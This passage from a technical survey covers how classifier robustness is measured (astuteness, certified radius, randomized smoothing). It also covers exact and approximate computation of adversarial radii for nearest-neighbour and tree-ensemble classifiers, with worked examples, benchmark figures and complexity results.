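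The usual measures therefore consider only inputs drawn from the data distribution. Robustness at radius r is the probability that ρ(f, x) ≥ r for a random input x. Astuteness also requires the answer to be right:

Ast(f, r) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y ]

where y is the label that comes with x. The literature on neural networks usually calls this robust accuracy. Computing it on a test set requires the exact radii, but bounds are easier to get. The share of test inputs that f gets right and that have a certificate of at least r is a lower bound, which Brau and colleagues call certified robust accuracy. The share that f still gets right under attack is an upper bound.

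Bastani and colleagues measure a network's robustness by its adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε, and its adversarial severity, which is the mean radius of those inputs. They report both because a network can fail on few inputs but need only a tiny change to fail on them. They consider frequency usually more important.

Yang and colleagues instead report what they call empirical robustness, the mean distance at which an attack succeeds over 100 test inputs that the classifier gets right. If the attack is optimal, this is the mean radius of those inputs. They score a defence by dividing the mean distance for the defended classifier by that for the undefended one. One weakness of this ratio is that each classifier has its own 100 inputs. If the defended classifier starts to misclassify the hardest inputs, they drop out of its average, and the defence's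 score may rise.

Means and robust accuracies can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose two classifiers, F and G, label the same five test inputs correctly, with these radii:

| Classifier | Radii | Mean radius | Astuteness at 0.5 | Astuteness at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 4.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| G | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

F has the larger mean because of a single input. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool F on four of five inputs but can't fool G on any. At a budget of 1, F has the higher astuteness, so astuteness at one radius isn't a safe summary either.

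Real networks show the same reversals. Risse and colleagues compared four hardened networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of the four had been adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on attacked inputs. This network had the lowest error, 38%, when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, but the highest, 92%, when the limit was 8/255. They also prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any finite number of times as the budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every budget on one list and the second has the lower error at every budget on the other. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied.

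Both groups recommend plotting robust accuracy against the budget. To avoid choosing r, Scionis and colleagues then rank defences by the area under this curve, relative to the best result any tested network achieves on each input. But the area under the curve is the mean radius, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, so their ranking would put F above G.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that the average certified radius can be badly misleading. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that the underlying classifier gives most often. If that label has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, then σΦ⁻¹(p) is a certified ℓ2 radius, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice one estimates p from N noisy copies, so the certified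 radius also depends on N.

Sun and colleagues take data with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier is constant, and so right on half the inputs. The other is right on every input with p = 0.9. Their mean certified radii are:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

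The order of the two classifiers changes twice, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. With enough copies, the constant classifier's mean grows without limit. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the certificate as raising it from 0 to 0.76, so the formula also favors improvements on easy inputs. When Sun and colleagues made training focus on easy inputs, partly by throwing out hard ones, they got the highest mean certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p.

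Even a mean of exact radii depends on which inputs are tested. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) observes that easy examples tend to have large radii and hard ones small radii. Comparing two classifiers by their mean radii can therefore be statistically weak if the test set has too many of either.

### Objections to the radius

A constant classifier has an infinite radius everywhere, so perfect robustness alone seems worthless. Astuteness partly addresses this problem by also requiring correct labels. On the three training points of the example, 1-NN labels every point correctly, with ℓ2 radii of 1 at a₁, √5 at a₂ and 1 at b. Its astuteness at r = 1 is 100%, compared with 67% for 3-NN, which mislabels b. At r = 2, however, the astuteness of 1-NN falls to 33%, while that of 3-NN remains 67%.

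The constant classifier wins at r = 2 with two of the three points, which is the best possible score. The points a₁ and b have different labels and are only 2 apart, so whatever label a classifier gives to the point halfway between them, at least one of the two has an adversarial example at distance 1. No classifier can therefore get all three points right with radii of 2. This result isn't a flaw in the measure, but it does show that a classifier can score well on astuteness at a large r by ignoring a class.

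Another objection is that the radius depends on the units. Suppose we record the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, so its values become ten times larger. The closest point to z in the old region of B moves from (1, 1) to (1, 10), and the ℓ∞ radius rises from 1 to 10 although the classifier has not changed. Changing the units can also change a k-NN classifier, because k-NN uses distances. If 1-NN runs on the new coordinates, the second coordinate dominates the choice of neighbour, and the tip of the cell of b moves to (1, 19.9). This is (1, 1.99) in the old units, so the decision boundary has moved too.

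The radius does depend on how the features are scaled, and the usual response is to fix the scale in advance. Yang and colleagues, for example, scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. Whether this makes sense depends on the attacker, who may find a full-range change much harder to make in one feature than in another. Comparing the radius with distances in the data also helps, because multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, but it doesn't help with features on different scales. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. A radius of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable goal for MNIST but an unrealistic one for the traffic signs. By the halfway argument, accuracy and robustness start to conflict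 at half these distances, which is 0.035 for the two closest traffic signs of different classes.

These distances are also relevant to the complaint that using a single r for all inputs is arbitrary. A pair of nearly identical signs limits how robust a classifier can be on that pair but has little bearing on the rest, so an r small enough for the closest pair may be needlessly small elsewhere. Comparing classifiers by their full curves avoids the choice of r when one classifier is better at every budget. The curves often cross, though, and then someone has to decide which budgets matter. Some classifiers instead adapt r to the input, which a later section covers.

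### How recent work uses the term

The word "radius" has several meanings in current papers. Brau and colleagues apply it to any ε at which f is robust, so one input has many radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues use "certified radius" for the largest radius that a given method can prove. Both are lower bounds on ρ. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore means that ρ is at least 0.5, while an attack that succeeds at distance 0.5 means that ρ is at most 0.5.

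Massena and colleagues extend the radius to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Changing one pixel's label rarely does serious harm, so they define a generalised radius as the smallest perturbation size that can cause a chosen amount of damage, such as pushing the share of correctly labelled pixels below some level. They compute lower bounds on this radius from a Lipschitz constant built into the network, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 pixel street scene.

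Some recent guarantees don't bound the radius at any particular input. Randomized smoothing may need 2,000 runs of the network per input, so Zargarbashi and colleagues replace it with a test that needs far less computation. They tune the test so that, on average over future inputs, the chance of approving an input whose label an attacker has changed is at most, say, 5%. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the test approved 56% of inputs at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. It cut the certification step from 1,950 runs to one. An approved input is probably stable, but the test doesn't prove that its own radius is at least 0.14.

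Robustness can also be certified using other distances. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) gives certificates for tree ensembles in the model's own path metric, and warns that they don't cover arbitrary changes to the raw input. These certificates can't be compared with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radii above.

*RAT* (2025) uses the radius as a confidence score to judge whether a neural network's prediction is likely to be right. Misclassified inputs tended to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones, and on many benchmarks the radius detected errors better than the usual confidence scores.

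Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, have the same purpose, but they keep the input fixed and measure how far the classifier's probabilities can move before its prediction changes. The classifier estimates a probability for every combination of label and features, then predicts the most probable label for the given features. The robustness value is the infimum of the sizes of perturbations to these probabilities at which another label can be predicted, or +∞ if there are none.

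Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to label A together with the observed features, and 0.1 to label B together with the same features. One way to perturb the model is to replace a share ε of its distribution with any other distribution. The worst choice puts all its weight on B with these features, so the two labels become equally probable when 0.3(1 − ε) = 0.1(1 − ε) + ε, which gives ε = 1/6. This number measures how wrong the model's probabilities can be, for instance because of unrepresentative training data, before the prediction changes. It doesn't limit what an attacker can do by altering the features, because the model assigns separate probabilities to a neighbouring input. In Detavernier and De Bock's experiments, predictions with higher robustness values were correct more often.

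## Computing the radius for one nearest neighbour

A computer can find the exact robustness radius of a 1-NN classifier, even for images with hundreds of pixels. Wang and colleagues gave the first algorithm for this in 2019. It splits the search for the closest adversarial example into small optimisation problems, one for each training point with a different label, and rules out nearly all of them without solving them.

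### One problem per training point

Let z be the input and A the label that the classifier gives it. Call the training points of class A a₁, a₂, … and all the other training points b₁, b₂, …. A change δ moves the input to z + δ. To lose the label A, the input has to end up closer to some bⱼ than to every aᵢ. For one bⱼ and one aᵢ, the condition is

‖z + δ − bⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − aᵢ‖²

When we multiply this out, ‖δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

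vᵢ · δ ≥ cᵢ, where vᵢ = bⱼ − aᵢ and cᵢ = (‖z − bⱼ‖² − ‖z − aᵢ‖²)/2

Equality holds on the bisector of aᵢ and bⱼ, the flat surface of points equally far from both. The problem for bⱼ is then

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to vᵢ · δ ≥ cᵢ for every i

Minimising a squared length under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic program, a standard type of problem with reliable solvers. Solving it for every bⱼ and taking the length of the shortest δ gives the robustness radius.

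The conditions don't need to compare bⱼ with the other b's, because if z + δ is closer to another b, its label still isn't A. Any point without the label A has some bⱼ as its nearest training point and therefore meets that bⱼ's conditions. Together, the problems cover exactly the region outside A, apart from ties on its border. Leaving out the comparisons between b's reduces each problem on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, from 59,999 conditions to about 6,000.

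Unless some aᵢ coincides with bⱼ, ties don't affect the radius, because a tiny further step towards bⱼ makes every inequality strict.

The three-point example has only one b, so there is only one problem to solve. With z = (0, 0), the vectors are v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (−2, 4), and c₁ = c₂ = 2. The conditions are 2δ₁ ≥ 2 and −2δ₁ + 4δ₂ ≥ 2, which describe the wedge-shaped cell of b. The shortest δ that satisfies both is (1, 1), with length √2 ≈ 1.414.

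To find the radius in ℓ∞ or ℓ1, one minimises that norm of δ under the same conditions. For ℓ∞, this means minimising a number t subject to those conditions and −t ≤ δᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate, which is a linear program. The classifier must still use Euclidean distance, because the bisectors are not flat under other distances.

### Why nobody has to draw the Voronoi diagram

The obvious alternative is to build the whole Voronoi diagram and measure the distance from z to each cell with another label. Wang and colleagues give the construction time as n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ for n points in d dimensions, which is fast in the plane, but for MNIST the second term is 60,000^392.

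The diagram takes so long to compute because it lists every corner and edge, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, the valid MNIST images, with each of 784 pixels between 0 and 1, form a cube with about 10²³⁶ corners. Yet 1,568 inequalities describe this cube completely, and finding its closest point to a given input is easy. Similarly, the full Voronoi diagram of n points in d dimensions can have on the order of n^⌈d/2⌉ pieces, but a single cell needs only n − 1 inequalities, and one quadratic program projects a point onto it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, use this property to train neural networks.

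Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan proved in 1980 that convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The 1-NN method solves at most n of them, so it also runs in polynomial time. For tree ensembles and neural networks with ReLU units, finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard, so no polynomial method exists unless P = NP. For k-NN, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change can be found in polynomial time for any fixed odd k, but with an exponent that grows with k.

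### A certificate from the dual problem

Any δ that meets the conditions for some bⱼ is a successful attack, up to ties, so its norm is an upper bound on the radius. Lower bounds come from the dual problem, which has one variable λᵢ ≥ 0 for each condition.

Suppose δ meets all the conditions for bⱼ. Each vᵢ · δ − cᵢ is then at least zero, and so is their sum with weights λᵢ. Subtracting that sum from ½‖δ‖² can only make it smaller. Writing w = Σ λᵢvᵢ and completing the square gives

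½‖δ‖² ≥ ½‖δ‖² − Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · δ − cᵢ) = ½‖δ − w‖² + Σ λᵢcᵢ − ½‖w‖² ≥ Σ λᵢcᵢ − ½‖w‖²

Call the last expression D(λ). It doesn't contain δ, so for any non-negative λ with D(λ) positive, every successful change towards bⱼ has length at least √(2D(λ)). The best λ makes this bound equal to the true minimum length, and the shortest change is then δ = w.

In the example,

D(λ) = 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ − ½[(2λ₁ − 2λ₂)² + (4λ₂)²]

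Wang and colleagues maximise such functions by greedy coordinate ascent. The algorithm starts with every λᵢ at zero, picks the variable whose slope promises the most improvement, sets it to its best value, and repeats. At the start of the example the two slopes are equal. Beginning with λ₁, the algorithm gives these values:

| Step | λ₁ | λ₂ | D(λ) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
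| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.342 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.400 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.996 | 1.411 |
| Limit | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.414 |

Every row is a valid certificate, so the algorithm can stop at any time. The limit, λ = (3/4, 1/4), also gives the shortest change, ¾(2, 0) + ¼(−2, 4) = (1, 1). A reader can check that no shorter change exists by putting this λ into D, without solving anything. With several b's, a certificate needs one list of λ's for each b, and the certified radius is the smallest of the resulting bounds.

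### Bounds that need only a formula

Step 1 in the table uses a single λᵢ, and in that case the best value has a formula. It is λᵢ = cᵢ/‖vᵢ‖² when cᵢ is positive, and the bound becomes

cᵢ/‖vᵢ‖ = (‖z − bⱼ‖² − ‖z − aᵢ‖²) / (2‖bⱼ − aᵢ‖)

This is the distance from z to the bisector of aᵢ and bⱼ. To make bⱼ the nearest training point, a change must cross every bisector that separates z from bⱼ, so it must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest one. The smallest of these lower bounds over all the b's is a certificate for the classifier. In the example, the bisector with a₁ is 1 away and the bisector with a₂ is about 0.447 away, so the certificate is 1. This is less than 1.414 because the closest point on the a₁ bisector, (1, 0), is still on a₂'s side of the other bisector.

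An older and simpler bound uses the triangle inequality. A change of length r moves z at most r closer to any bⱼ and at most r farther from its nearest aᵢ, so the label cannot change as long as 2r is less than the gap between z's distances to the nearest bⱼ and the nearest aᵢ. In the example the gap is √20 − 4 ≈ 0.472, so the certified radius is only 0.236.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove that the bisector bound is never worse. The reason is visible in the formula. Since ‖z − bⱼ‖² − ‖z − aᵢ‖² is the difference of the two distances times their sum, the bisector bound equals the triangle bound multiplied by

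(‖z − bⱼ‖ + ‖z − aᵢ‖) / ‖bⱼ − aᵢ‖

This factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. It is about 4.24 for a₁ and b, because they are close together and z is far from both.

The improvement is also large on real data. Voráček and Hein study nearest-prototype classifiers, which work like 1-NN but compare the input with a smaller set of learned points instead of the training data. For their MNIST classifier with 4,000 such points, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 0.39 with the triangle bound and 1.86 with the bisector bound. Requiring pixels to stay between 0 and 1 raised it to 1.96, against an exact mean of 1.99. For an earlier classifier of the same kind, the triangle bound had certified 34.4% of test images at radius 1.58, about half the exact figure of 67.1%.

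The bisector bound is sometimes exact, and a simple check can show this. Let p be the closest point to z on the farthest bisector of the b that determines the bound. If p is at least as close to this b as to every aᵢ, it lies on the decision boundary and the bound is the radius. The check fails in the example, where p = (1, 0) is closer to a₂ than to b, but it gave the exact ℓ2 radius for about a third of the correctly classified MNIST images.

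The triangle bound works for any distance, so it remains useful when the bisectors aren't flat. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, uses it for nearest-neighbour classifiers whose distance function varies across the input space. The 1-NN label stays the same while 2κ‖δ‖ is less than the gap, where κ limits how fast the distances can change as the input moves. For Euclidean distance, κ is 1.

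### Skipping almost all of the work

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow. For an MNIST test image, about 54,000 training images show other digits, and each requires solving a separate problem with thousands of dual variables. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver takes 20 seconds for one problem with 6,000 training points. At that rate, computing the radius for one test image would take more than twelve days.

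Most of the dual variables are zero at the best solution, where λᵢ can be positive only if z + δ lies on the bisector of aᵢ and bⱼ. In 100 MNIST problems, this was true of about 50 training images on average. This sparsity helps greedy coordinate ascent, which starts with all the variables at zero and changes one at a time. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, the method was more than 60 times as fast as three general-purpose solvers.

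Comparing distances is enough to remove many variables before solving. Suppose the example had another class A point at (0, −10). The input z is already on b's side of the bisector between b and the new point, and is 2.83 away from that bisector. The point (1, 2) is an adversarial example at distance 2.236, so the shortest change is at most that long and cannot reach the bisector. The new point's λ must therefore be zero and can be left out of the problem.

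A screening rule saves the most computation by removing whole problems. Suppose the algorithm has already found an adversarial example. A change that makes bⱼ the nearest neighbour must cross the bisector of bⱼ and each aᵢ that is closer to z than bⱼ is. If any of these bisectors is farther from z than the known adversarial example, no such change can be an improvement, and the algorithm can skip bⱼ. In the example, a second B point at (6, 6) would have bisectors 4.43 away from z, so the solution at distance 1.414 rules it out.

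The rule works best when a good adversarial example turns up early, so the algorithm sorts the b's by distance from z and starts with the closest. On MNIST, it solved an average of 2.53 problems per image, out of about 54,000. Without sorting, it solved 25.49, and the time per image rose from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds. The screening compared each bⱼ with only eight training images of the current class. Skipping problems doesn't make the result less exact, because each skipped problem has a certificate that it could not have produced a shorter change.

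### Why walking straight towards a training point fails

A much simpler attack moves z in a straight line towards each bⱼ in turn, stops when the label changes, and keeps the shortest move. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) state in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that this finds the optimal adversarial example when k = 1. The three-point example refutes this claim. The line from z to b enters the cell of b at (1, 2), which is 2.236 from z, while the closest adversarial examples are 1.414 from z.

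The error has no upper limit, even with only two training points. Let a₁ = (0, h) and b = (2, h), and keep z at the origin. The bisector is the vertical line x₁ = 1, so the radius is 1 for every h. The straight path to b reaches that line halfway, at (1, h/2), after a distance of √(1 + h²/4). This distance is 2.24 for h = 4, 10.05 for h = 20, and about 100 for h = 200. Most of the movement is parallel to the border, which does not help change the label.

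With only these two training points, the straight line gives the true radius of 1 if z starts at a₁, because the path to b meets the bisector of a₁ and b at a right angle. But a test input rarely sits on a training point, and with more training points the straight line can fail even there, because another point of class A may be nearest where the line crosses the bisector. Wang and colleagues pointed out the mistake. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), a follow-up to Sitawarin and Wagner's work, describes quadratic programming as the exact method for k = 1, but one that takes too much computation on real datasets because it requires solving many large quadratic programs. For 1-NN on MNIST, screening largely overcomes this problem.

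### Measurements from 2019

Wang and colleagues computed exact ℓ2 radii for 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. They compared these radii with the results of their certificate and of several attacks. One attack, from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), replaces the nearest neighbour with a vote of all the training points, in which a point at distance t has weight e^(−t²). This smooths the classifier, giving it a gradient that an attacker can follow. Another attack moves the image towards the average image of a different class.

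| Method | MNIST, mean ℓ2 distance | Fashion-MNIST, mean ℓ2 distance | MNIST, total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisector certificate | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| Exact radius | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
| First quadratic program only | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| First ten quadratic programs | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| Smoothed substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
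| Straight line, one target | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 |
| Towards a class average | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

A change of length 1.491 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.053. The straight-line attack with one target overestimated the radius by 24% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. Using ten targets reduced the error only slightly and took almost three times as long as the exact method. The smoothed classifier had smaller errors, of 8% and 12%, but its border is in a slightly different place. In the three-point example, all the training points are equally far from the tip (1, 1), so A has two thirds of the weight there and the smoothed border must lie farther out.

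Solving only the first quadratic program gave a mean radius within 3% of the exact one on both datasets, and solving ten matched it to three decimals. An attacker can therefore stop early, since almost all of the remaining work goes into proving that no closer adversarial example exists. The certificate was 8% too low on MNIST and 5% too low on Fashion-MNIST.

These radii allow pixel values below 0 and above 1. An attacker who has to submit a valid image may need a larger change, so the radii slightly understate the classifier's robustness. Voráček and Hein kept pixel values between 0 and 1 and found that 1-NN keeps 52.1% accuracy on MNIST under ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and 23.7% under changes of up to 2. The first result is consistent with a mean radius of about 1.5.

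### Comparison with neural networks

Wang and colleagues also compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. The network had no added defences against attacks. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Error not ruled out by a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
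| MNIST, 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

For 1-NN, the last two columns agree because the method is exact. The network's true error under the worst possible attack lies between its two figures, and the certificate used for it couldn't guarantee robustness for any image. On MNIST, 1-NN is clearly more robust than this network. On Fashion-MNIST, its lead under attack is less than four points, and its ordinary error is more than twice the network's. Wang and colleagues note that 1-NN's ordinary error is high on harder images such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they don't claim that it is the better model.

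We can conclude little from this comparison about networks trained for robustness. Voráček and Hein list two such networks with ordinary accuracy above 98% on MNIST and certified accuracy of about 93% when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. With changes of only 0.1, they could certify 78.3% of images for 1-NN. This is better than the 73% implied by Wang and colleagues' error rate, probably largely because of the limits on pixel values. In ℓ2, at a radius of 1.58, the best network with a deterministic certificate reached at least 62.8%, compared with 47.3% for 1-NN. Learned prototypes did better than both, at 73.0%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still cites this result in arguing that prototype classifiers are robust because of how they are built.

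Adversarial training, one of the two main ways to train a robust network, uses attacked images as training data. It gives good results against known attacks, but Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the resulting networks are hard to certify and may fail against stronger attacks. These networks can also fail abruptly outside the range they were trained for. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a well-known MNIST network trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3. At 0.4, its accuracy under two standard attacks was 2.6%. Their own network, trained against an attacker that could move each training image anywhere in its Voronoi cell, was 76.3% accurate.

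Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst possible loss. Most current methods compute this bound by passing a range of values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to get a range for each score. The ranges are wider than necessary, but training keeps them narrow. The best recent methods, including the one Melis and colleagues propose, combine this with adversarial training.

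Training a network for certified robustness still makes it much less accurate on unaltered images. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method with the same care and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that recent progress was smaller than it appeared from the original papers, especially at larger radii, and that no method was best everywhere.

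Adversarially trained networks can now classify images that are far too difficult for plain 1-NN. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 hardened CIFAR-10 networks and 30 hardened ImageNet networks from the RobustBench ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for eleven hardened ImageNet networks that label 70–79% of unaltered photographs correctly. Their accuracy is 39–54% when AutoAttack can change each colour value by up to 4/255. Because an attack can miss changes that would cause errors, these last figures are upper bounds on accuracy under the worst allowed change.

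Exact answers for networks still take a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 60 robustness questions about six networks with certified training, on CIFAR-10 and another set of small photographs. A leading verifier had failed to settle some of them even when given a lot of computation. The report describes complete verification as a growing bottleneck, since better training has little practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

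## When the number of regions explodes

The exact method for 1-NN solves at most one small problem per training point. With three neighbours, the label depends on which three training points are closest, and the MNIST training images form about 36 trillion sets of three.

### Cutting a classifier into convex pieces

Yang and colleagues describe nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers in a common form. An (s, m)-decomposition of a classifier f divides the input space into s convex pieces, each defined by at most m linear inequalities. The classifier gives the same label everywhere inside a piece. Neighbouring pieces may share a label, as the 1-NN cells of a₁ and a₂ do.

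| Classifier | One piece for each | Pieces, s | Inequalities per piece, m | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, n training points | training point | n | n − 1 | MNIST: 60,000 pieces, 59,999 inequalities each |
| k-NN, n training points | set of k training points | n choose k | k(n − k) | MNIST with k = 3: 3.6 × 10¹³ pieces, 179,991 inequalities each |
| Tree with L leaves and depth D | leaf | L | D | Depth 5: up to 32 pieces, 5 inequalities each |
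| T such trees | choice of one leaf per tree | L^T | DT | 100 trees of depth 5: up to 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ pieces, 500 inequalities each |

For k-NN, the piece for a set of k training points contains the inputs closer to every point in the set than to any of the other n − k points. Each comparison is a linear inequality whose boundary is the bisector between the two points. The same k points vote on every input in the piece, so all of these inputs get the same label. This division is called the order-k Voronoi diagram. For a tree ensemble, a piece contains the inputs that reach a particular leaf in each tree, so the sum of the leaf values is constant within the piece.

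We can see this for k = 3 by adding a fourth training point, b′ = (4, 4), of class B to the three-point example. Any three of the four points are the three nearest to an input when the remaining point is the farthest from it.

| Farthest point | Voters | Inputs in the piece | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| b′ | a₁, a₂, b | x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 | A |
| a₁ | a₂, b, b′ | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | B |
| a₂ | a₁, b, b′ | x₂ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ x₁ | B |
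| b | a₁, a₂, b′ | none | A |

The last piece is empty because b lies halfway between a₁ and b′, so at least one of those two is always as far from the input as b is, or farther. The input z = (0, 0) has label A, and the closest points labelled B are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The radius at z is therefore 2, compared with √2 for 1-NN on the same four points.

Empty pieces are common, so the counts in the first table can be far too high. If 100 training points lie on a line, the three nearest to any input are always three in a row, which leaves only 98 non-empty pieces out of 161,700. For trees, a piece is empty if it combines a leaf that requires x₁ ≤ 1 with a leaf of another tree that requires x₁ > 3. Yang and colleagues found that most combinations of leaves were empty for random forests trained on real data.

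With few features, the number of regions stays manageable. A hundred trees of depth 5 contain at most 3,100 thresholds, which with two features divide the plane into at most about 2.4 million boxes. With hundreds of features, the same counting argument gives a limit too large to be useful.

### Searching every piece

Yang and colleagues' region-based attack finds the closest point in every piece that has a different label from x, then keeps the closest of these points:

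ρ(f, x) = min over pieces Pᵢ with another label of ( min over x' in Pᵢ of ‖x' − x‖ )

As with 1-NN, the inner problem is a quadratic program for ℓ2 and a linear program for ℓ1 or ℓ∞. In the ℓ1 version, a variable tⱼ limits the change in coordinate j, and the program minimises t₁ + … + t_d. The program has 2d variables and m + 2d inequalities.

Ordinary trees don't need a solver, because each piece is a box, and moving every coordinate to the nearest value the box allows gives the closest point. The general method also covers trees whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

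The total running time is s · poly(m, d), where s is the number of pieces, m the number of inequalities and d the number of features. For a fixed k, or a fixed number of trees, this is polynomial in the size of the training set, but it can still be too slow in practice. At a thousand pieces per second, an exact search for 3-NN on MNIST would take more than a thousand years for one image. Yang and colleagues therefore used the exact attack only for 1-NN and single trees.

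### Searching only the nearby pieces

The approximate attack picks the s′ training points closest to x among those whose training label differs from f(x), and searches only the pieces that contain these points. This takes s′ · poly(m, d) time. Yang and colleagues set s′ to 50 for 3-NN and 100 for random forests.

They argue that the result is always a valid adversarial example, because each of these pieces contains a training point with another label. But this assumes that the classifier labels that training point correctly. In the four-point example, 3-NN labels b as B, so an attacker who starts at b needs a point that 3-NN labels A. The approximate attack searches the pieces that contain a₁ and a₂, but 3-NN misclassifies both points and labels both pieces B. The region of A is only 2 away from b, at (2, 2), but the attack misses it because it contains no training point.

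A program therefore has to check the label of each piece it searches. Searching more training points doesn't guarantee success, because n points lie in at most n pieces, and there may be many more pieces.

For 1-NN, every piece contains a training point, and the approximation works well. On nine data sets with features between 0 and 1, its mean ℓ∞ distance was at most 0.003 above the exact radius. The approximation was less reliable for random forests. On one Fashion-MNIST task, it gave a mean distance of 0.246, while an attack that used only the forest's outputs achieved a mean of 0.188.

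### How hard the exact problem is

Theorists usually study a yes/no version of the problem: does any input within a given distance of x have a different label? NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

Barceló and colleagues answer the question for k-NN under three distances. Wang and colleagues attribute the hardness result for tree ensembles to Kantchelian and colleagues, and the one for ReLU neural networks to *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017). The k-NN rows below use the same distance to choose the neighbours and to measure the change.

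| Classifier | Distance | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, any fixed odd k | ℓ2 | polynomial | Barceló and colleagues |
| k-NN, k as a parameter | ℓ2 | W[1]-hard | Barceló and colleagues |
| k-NN, k part of the input | ℓ2 | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| k-NN, every odd k from 1 up | ℓ1 | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| k-NN on 0/1 inputs, every odd k from 1 up | Hamming (number of differing positions) | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
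| Fixed number of trees | ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change | polynomial | Yang and colleagues |
| Any number of trees | | NP-hard | Kantchelian and colleagues |
| ReLU network | | NP-hard | Katz and colleagues |

**Euclidean k-NN with fixed k.** If a ball grows around the input until it contains (k + 1)/2 training points of one class, that class wins the vote. For B to win, some (k + 1)/2 points of class B must be closer to the input than all but (k − 1)/2 points of class A. An algorithm can try every choice of B points to bring close and A points to ignore, solving one quadratic program for each. In the four-point example, b and b′ must both be closer than the A point that is not ignored. Ignoring a₂ gives (2, 0), and ignoring a₁ gives (0, 2). The number of choices grows roughly like n^k, which is polynomial for fixed k.

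**Euclidean k-NN with growing k.** An algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps and one that takes n^k steps both run in polynomial time for each fixed k. But with n = 60,000 and k = 9, the first takes 31 million steps and the second about 10⁴³. W[1]-hardness means that, under widely believed assumptions, no algorithm solves the problem in f(k) · n^c steps, for any function f and constant c.

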